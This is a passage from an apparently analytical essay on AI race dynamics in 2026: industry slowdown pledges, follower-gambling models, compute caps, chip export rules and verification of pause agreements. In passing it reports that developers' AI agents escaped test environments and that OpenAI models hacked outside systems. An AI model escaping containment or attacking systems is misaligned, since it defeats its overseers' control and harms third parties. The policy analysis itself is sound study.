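On 12 September Amodei published the first of his essays on slowing down, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had all said they supported its direction. Hassabis was more guarded, saying that the details needed working through. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

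Amodei's rivals might have become more cautious even without his example. Altman had already raised the idea of a coordinated pause at a staff meeting, which the press reported the day before the essay appeared. The companies also faced the same pressures: their agents had escaped from test environments, employees were resigning, and members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections. When companies respond to shared pressures in similar ways, it can look like the copying in the AI race experiment, where players copied each other's last move.

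Anthropic and OpenAI had commercial reasons not to follow through. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that AI stocks fell after the endorsements, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who had worked on AI for the Trump administration, dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the endorsements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

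On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan argues that it does not slow the race. Amodei called it only "a start". OpenAI launched many products on the day of the signing, including a new personal assistant.

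Outside evaluation is the best example of one company's commitment later appearing at another. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators permanent, employee-level access, whatever its rivals did. The accord came 17 days later. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had this access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

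This is some evidence that rivals can follow a leader's example, but by then the White House had asked both companies for much the same thing. Giving evaluators access is also far less of a burden on a company than a three-month delay, so a rival that copies a leader's decision to give access might not copy a delay.

Anthropic seems to have slowed some of its work too. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (Beijing Business Today [北京商报], 2026), an article on OpenAI's second pause, reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze the settings of some reinforcement-learning environments, and paused non-essential training. The newspaper presents these steps as a response to Anthropic's own models escaping from test environments, not as a response to OpenAI. If the report is right, two of the leading developers were slowing parts of their work at around the same time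 for similar reasons, which makes it even harder to tell whether either was reacting to the other.

### New models from Google, Anthropic and China

The companies kept releasing models. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The first therefore came out no earlier than about the end of September, when OpenAI's second pause was ending. On 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon, then available only to selected users, took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

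Google released four models in a row after OpenAI stopped, but the timing doesn't support the idea that Google was exploiting OpenAI's restraint. Google had only six days between OpenAI's announcement and the end of the pause, far too little time to plan, train and test a new generation of models. At least the early releases must have been well under way before 25 September. A company could move a launch forward by a week or two to take advantage of a rival's trouble, but no public evidence shows whether Google did.

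AI companies seemed to release as many new models that autumn as before, which suggests that the September endorsements did not lead to a large, immediate slowdown. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a company that slowed its research in September could keep releasing finished models for months. By mid-November OpenAI itself had released GPT-6.2 Astra, one version after the model it had held back.

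China's public response was hostile. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead in AI would put America and everyone else in serious danger. The Chinese government called this fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mind among people in Chinese AI.

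Amodei's call to slow down was poor reassurance because it promised to slow only as far as America could while staying ahead. A Chinese reader could take it as a plan to preserve the American lead, and Trump soon encouraged that reading by telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Yet Condon reports that in the same week Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers. So the Chinese government rejected Amodei's framing but not all cooperation. Neither the rejection nor the agreement shows what Chinese developers did with their chips.

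OpenAI seems to have concluded that pausing alone puts a developer at a disadvantage. In October, it called for pacing through government measures and collective action among developers, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and at the end of November it proposed shared limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026), the company said its pause hurt its competitive position and argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. One would expect a company to say this if it thought rivals would carry on regardless, but the claim also helps OpenAI argue for rules that bind those rivals.

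### What would count as a follower gambling more

A busy release schedule isn't gambling. A company that brings out a slightly better model every two weeks may be following the most predictable plan available. To show that a follower had gambled more because a rival slowed down, one would want to see something like this:

- Soon after learning of the delay, the follower moves a large share of its chips from a tested training method to an untried one.
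- More of its large training runs fail, while the ones that succeed produce bigger jumps than before.
- Developers that could gain first place from the delay change their plans more than developers that could not.

Nobody has reported any of these in connection with the 2026 pauses. The first would be visible only inside the company. Companies have little reason to publicise failed runs, so outsiders mostly see the successes, and a series of successes looks much the same whether the range of possible outcomes was wide or narrow. Carbon's nine-point gain could equally have come from a successful gamble or from a bigger training run that went according to plan.

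A company that cut back on safety would leave more evidence. It might shorten the time between finishing a model and releasing it, drop tests it had run on earlier models, or invoke its competitor clause. Outside testers might also find its new safeguards weaker than its old ones.

There is evidence that AI developers were careless about safety in 2026, but none that a rival's delay caused it. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This happened before any of the public slowdowns, which suggests that developers can neglect safety even when no leader has paused. GLM-5.3's weak safeguards would show that Zhipu had reduced its precautions only if its earlier models were better protected. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests more care, but OpenAI was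 the company that had just paused, not a follower.

Any response to pauses this short should have been tiny, so the lack of evidence doesn't mean that followers failed to respond. In the model of a follower choosing between safe and risky approaches, an 11-day stop brings the leader about 0.36 months closer. If gambling loses a follower only expected progress, a follower that needs eight months' worth of progress to win would reduce its spread from 4.0 to 3.8, and one that needs five months' worth would reduce it from 2.0 to 1.6. With the private cost used earlier, a follower that had given up would start gambling again only if it needed between about 9.6 and 10 months' worth. These figures assume that OpenAI was the only company to beat.

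The usual measures of distance between developers would not reveal such a change either. A developer's measured lag can grow by weeks just because it has released nothing new, and variation that large would hide an effect of a few days.

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could gather better evidence by recording, before the next pause, how each company divides its chips between proven and untried methods and how long it tests each model. They could then compare those figures with the same figures after a rival pauses. Their agreements with the companies would have to cover such questions. The comparison would include only two companies that are almost equally advanced, so it would not show how a Chinese developer several months behind would react, which is the reaction Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about most.

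## Whether compute regulation could prevent more gambling

If every gamble that could put a follower ahead of the leader requires a very large training run, a government could prevent those gambles by limiting compute. The leader could then slow down without prompting any follower to gamble.

Compute is easier to control than ideas or talent. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons: outsiders can detect large amounts of it, governments can deny people access to it, regulators can measure it, and only a few companies supply the chips. Regulation could take at least three forms, which would affect a follower's choices differently:

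- A cap limits the largest training run that any developer may carry out, including the leader.
- A restriction reduces the compute available to followers only, as American export controls do for Chinese companies.
- A tax or subsidy changes the price of compute, either for everyone or for chosen developers.

### Capping the largest runs

In the model of the follower's choice, a follower picks a spread (the standard deviation of its progress, in months) and gives up value equal to 2% of the prize for each unit of spread. A follower that needs eight months' worth of progress to pass the leader chooses a spread of 3.5 and wins 15% of the time. If a cap rules out every plan with a spread above 2 and leaves the others unchanged, the follower chooses 2. Its chance of winning falls to 7%, which is still worth more than the 4% of the prize it gives up.

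Without the cap, a follower that needs nine months' worth would choose a spread of 3.7. With the cap, its best gamble would mean giving up the equivalent of 4% of the prize for only a 2.3% chance of winning, so it stops trying to overtake.

The cap does nothing to stop a follower that stays in the race from cutting back on safety. For the follower that needs eight months' worth of progress, a three-month pause by the leader still raises the value of an extra week of progress from 1.8% to 5.8% of the prize.

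### Restricting followers alone

Restricting a follower's compute slows its ordinary work as well as its risky projects. Suppose the restriction cuts its expected progress by one month, whatever spread it chooses. A follower that needed eight months of progress is then in the same position as one that needed nine. It raises its spread from 3.5 to 3.7, although its chance of winning falls from 15% to 10%. If the restriction cuts its expected progress by more than about 1.6 months, it gives up.

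A cap removes a follower's risky options, while a restriction that slows the follower can leave them available and make steady work less likely to be enough. If gambling had no private cost, the same losses of one and two months would raise the follower's spread from 4.0 to 4.5 and 4.9. But the restriction does reduce the reward for cutting safety. After a loss of one month, an extra week is worth 1.2% of the prize instead of 1.8%.

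Restricting a highly hostile follower's compute could push it out of the race. But if the follower had been level with the leader, the restriction could instead push it back to the distance at which such followers cut corners in the model in *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022).

The table shows how these policies would combine with the earlier example of a three-month delay and three followers.

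| Policy | Spread, 8 months behind | Spread, 4 months behind | Spread, 1 month behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Delay alone | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Delay, with spread capped at 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Delay, with each follower losing one month | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Delay, with each follower losing three months | 0 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.3 |

The cap works best here because it keeps the distant follower out without affecting the other two. Under the cap, the distant follower would come in only after a delay of about 3.5 months instead of 2.4, and with a spread of 2 instead of 3.8. A mild restriction also works well. A severe one offsets the delay for the followers, so they gamble exactly as much as they did before the leader slowed down.

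### How restrictions lengthen the lead

Restrictions look better in Gan's two-country model, where a slower follower gives the leader more time to pause. Chip controls mainly reduce the follower's own research, while better security and protection against distillation reduce diffusion from the leader.

Gan shows that a small percentage cut in the follower's own research lengthens its catch-up time by about that percentage of the calendar lag. The same cut in diffusion lengthens it by about that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the lag is four months instead, the cut in research adds about 0.4 months and the cut in diffusion adds about 0.8.

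The next table gives Gan's results for larger changes. The leader does safety research during its pause, and the danger from both countries ends when either finishes.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause | Chance with the longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
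| Own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion is halved | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

Most of the benefit of hardware restrictions comes from the leader using the extra time. If the leader pauses for 12 months with or without them, the restrictions reduce the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage point. The follower in Gan's model can't choose a riskier method when its chips run short. If real followers did, some of this benefit would disappear.

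### Taxing or subsidising compute

A tax on large experimental runs would raise the private cost of gambling. If the tax doubled that cost, the follower that needs eight months' worth of progress would only lower its spread from 3.5 to 3.1. It would stop gambling altogether once the cost reached about 2.3 times its original level.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how the price of compute affects safety-cutting. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all the developers' performance added together. Performance is

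p = B·X_p^β

and the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the compute a developer spends on performance and on safety. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and α and β measure how strongly each responds to more compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

When the developers are identical, a higher price for all of them makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, because multiplying both kinds of spending by c multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by c^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5. If θ is 1.5, doubling all spending multiplies those odds by 0.84, so cheaper compute raises the risk of disaster and a tax lowers it. If θ is 0.5, doubling all spending multiplies the odds by 1.19, so a tax raises the risk.

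It isn't clear which case fits frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which, as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. This suggests that cheap compute isn't necessarily dangerous. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whether scarcer resources make AGI safer depends instead on the number of firms.

A government could instead subsidise one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy makes the chance of disaster as small as one likes. The other developers can hardly compete, so the subsidised one can slow down, use most of its cheap compute for safety, and still stay ahead. But this works only if the developer mainly wants to win, because one that valued more powerful AI for its own sake might spend the subsidy on going faster.

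Smaller subsidies can backfire. As one developer's compute gets cheaper, the chance of disaster at first rises unless θ is low, and falls only once the subsidy is very large. When Jensen and colleagues halved the price for one of two developers, the best choice of recipient depended on θ:

- With a moderately high θ, subsidising the more productive developer was best, because a bigger lead gave it room to spend on safety.
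- With a very high θ, giving no subsidy was best.
- With a low θ, if either developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive one was better than subsidising the other. A bigger gap would have pushed the weaker developer to cut corners.

Favoring the more careful developer is not reliably safer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer believes that safety is trivially easy, subsidizing its rival is better. When the developers' beliefs about safety are closer, subsidizing the more careful one often increases the danger. If the more careful developer is the one that expects to lose more in a disaster, subsidizing the other is often better, because the careful one will cut safety less when it falls behind.

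Jensen and colleagues solved the model numerically at many chosen values, so these results are patterns rather than theorems. The developers in their model also can't drop out or choose how unpredictable their research will be. Still, a government that wanted to create a safe leader would have reason to worry about increasing its lead by too little. In the follower model, a modest subsidy that moved the leader one month further ahead would raise the follower's spread from 3.5 to 3.7, the same effect as a restriction that delayed the follower by a month.

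### Gambles that need little compute

A cap on the size of training runs prevents gambling only if long shots need large runs. A follower might instead run many small experiments, each well under the limit, to look for a new algorithm. If each experiment had an independent 3% chance of a breakthrough, 20 of them would have a 46% chance of producing at least one breakthrough.

A restriction could even push a follower toward riskier plans. Suppose losing chips sets it back a month on the known recipe, less on riskier plans, and not at all on plans with a spread of 4 or more. The follower that needed eight months' worth of progress then chooses a spread of 3.9 and wins 16% of the time, slightly more often than before. If the known recipe is set back two months, the follower chooses a spread of 4. Because the restriction doesn't slow its best gamble, this follower never gives up, unlike the one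 whose long shots were also slowed.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives several reasons to doubt that capped developers would make much faster algorithmic progress. The people who build bigger training runs may not be the people who invent algorithms, and a lack of money probably isn't what holds back algorithmic research. A company that could easily find better algorithms should already be doing so. Some improvements also appear, or become worthwhile, only at large scale.

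These are good reasons to expect a partial shift rather than a complete one. A breakthrough in a small experiment usually still has to work in a large run before it yields a frontier model, and the cap would stop that run. The exception is a breakthrough that greatly reduces the compute required, and a capped developer would look hardest for that kind. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so the search for algorithms also uses a lot of compute. Regulators could slow that search by limiting a developer's total compute, but not by limiting only its largest run.

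A fixed compute cap also becomes less strict over time because of the falling training costs that Pilz and colleagues describe. If the compute required for a given performance halved every year, then after three years an unchanged cap would allow performance that had initially required eight times the capped amount.

Researchers who favor using compute in regulation accept part of this objection. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute indicates a model's capabilities and risks, but that it will become a less useful guide if a new way of building AI breaks that link. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. On that view, a large training run should lead regulators to examine a model more closely, then decide what to do based on its measured capabilities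 and risks. But if regulators wait to measure the finished model, they are too late to stop its developer from taking the gamble of building it.

### What happens when a cap ends

Chips keep accumulating while a cap is in force, so lifting the cap could cause a sudden jump in capability. People call the unused potential a compute overhang. AI Impacts argues that a jump would happen only if the cap ended or failed suddenly and developers could catch up with where they would have been without it.

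*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a way to estimate the second. In the model, a developer's compute doubles every six months, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to repeat the full-speed path. If it uses half anyway, the equations imply that it finishes 11.2 months after starting, instead of 18, so the one-year stop delays the finish by only about five months. The developer also crosses the upper half of the capability scale, where most of the danger lies, in 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

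That probably overstates the jump. In the model, compute grows at the same rate whatever developers do, but a cap that reduced their income and investors' enthusiasm would also reduce their orders for chips. AI Impacts adds that developers learn from each large run how to do the next one. A company that skipped several sizes would waste some of its compute when it tried to catch up.

The first condition depends on politics. A cap might expire, courts might strike it down, or the government might abandon it in a panic about a foreign breakthrough. US compute rules have already changed direction quickly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials began reviewing some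 chip exports to China case by case in January 2026, instead of presuming they would refuse them. The eligible chips included Nvidia's H200. By November the government was tightening its controls again.

A developer that expects a cap to end soon can store chips and choose which long shots to try first. AI Impacts suggests a cap that rises gradually, or a rule that allows larger runs if they pass a safety audit. Either would make a sudden release of unused compute less likely. A tax creates less of a problem because it makes chips more expensive, so developers buy fewer and have less unused compute to release later.

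### The American rule of 19 November 2026

A cap in one country doesn't bind developers elsewhere. If the United States limited only American companies' largest training runs, a Chinese follower would face a slower leader and keep all its risky options, as in the earlier table's row for delay alone. AI Impacts warns that very strict American rules could drive companies abroad or quickly make the remaining ones irrelevant.

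The United States can, however, influence foreign developers through the chips they use. It already required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But a Chinese company could rent chips in someone else's data centre, in Malaysia for example, without importing or owning any.

The new rule targets remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence if they know that their advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and linked data centres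 count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also tightens control over foreign developers' compute by adding licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. But it removes the 2025 system's export classification for model weights, which was never enforced but might have limited diffusion.

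This is a restriction on followers, not a cap. It reduces the total compute that Chinese companies can rent but lets them use the rest for any experiment. The follower model therefore predicts that they will gamble more if they lose a little compute and less if they lose a lot.

The first reports suggest that losing compute would greatly slow at least one company's releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, but expects this to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely.

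Moonshot's best model was about three months behind the closed frontier in early December. In the model, a follower that far behind needs seven months' worth of progress in four months to pass a leader working at full speed, and it chooses a spread of 3.1. If twice the interval means half the progress, the follower loses two months' worth, which puts it in the position of one that needs nine, and its spread rises to 3.7. It would give up only after losing about 2.6 months' worth. The model's numbers are invented, and Moonshot can make money without ever leading, but the example shows how a severe restriction could still leave a close follower gambling more.

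The best evidence of a change in methods concerns Zhipu AI, also called Z.AI. The Business Times reports that its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, is behind schedule, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation. The new chip rule could delay it further, into 2027. On 23 November the company instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times that size.

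GLM-5.4 looks like a restricted developer's attempt to replace scale with better methods, but it is weak evidence of gambling. It came out four days after the rule took effect, so the rule can't have prompted its design, although earlier shortages might have. Improving a proven model may also have been the safer choice while a much bigger one was delayed. Zhipu hasn't abandoned GLM-5.5, and nobody has reported how the company divides its chips between tested and untested ideas.

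Distillation safeguards and chip controls tightened at around the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure from both the American government and American AI companies. If the delays continue, Chinese developers' choices over the next year will test the claim that scarcity leads to gambling better than any evidence available now.

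### Why a pause agreement weakens as chips accumulate

A cap that covered all developers, including foreign ones, would need an international agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan studies an agreement between two countries to stop capability research but continue safety research. Each country would gain most by advancing secretly while the other waits. In the paper's example, each country gets 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it breaches the agreement undetected, and 1.0 if they race.

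If inspectors catch a breach in time, the other country restarts and the country that cheated gets a payoff of only 1.0, instead of the 3.2 it would get if it weren't caught. A 32% chance of catching a breach in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is the value of complying.

"In time" means before the follower reaches the leader's frozen capability. Catching up would take the follower 12 months at first, but less as both countries install more chips. Inspectors then have to find breaches faster to provide the same deterrence, which costs more. Once the follower could catch up in less than about 6.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

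| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the example ends |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| Both countries carry out equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

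Compute regulation could directly help prevent more gambling by stopping the growth of the follower's research capacity. By Gan's equation, this would stop the catch-up time from shrinking. A cap on training runs wouldn't, because chips accumulate even if nobody uses them for a large run. An agreement that also limited the installation of new chips could therefore last longer than one that limited only their use.

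The dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration. With the risks from his main scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader wouldn't dare to restart after a breach during the first six months. Its threat to restart wouldn't be credible until safety research had made a race less deadly, and cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Cooperation also requires that being overtaken temporarily matter a great deal, because in the main example a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the frozen leader, but the leader would still finish first after resuming on schedule at month 36.

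Gan assumes that a secret programme advances steadily, but one that gambled might catch up much sooner. If monitoring were just enough to deter a steady breach at the start of the pause, inspectors would have only a 17% chance of discovering a programme that succeeded within six months. To deter gambles as well, an agreement would need more monitoring from the beginning, or limits on the secret compute such a programme could use.
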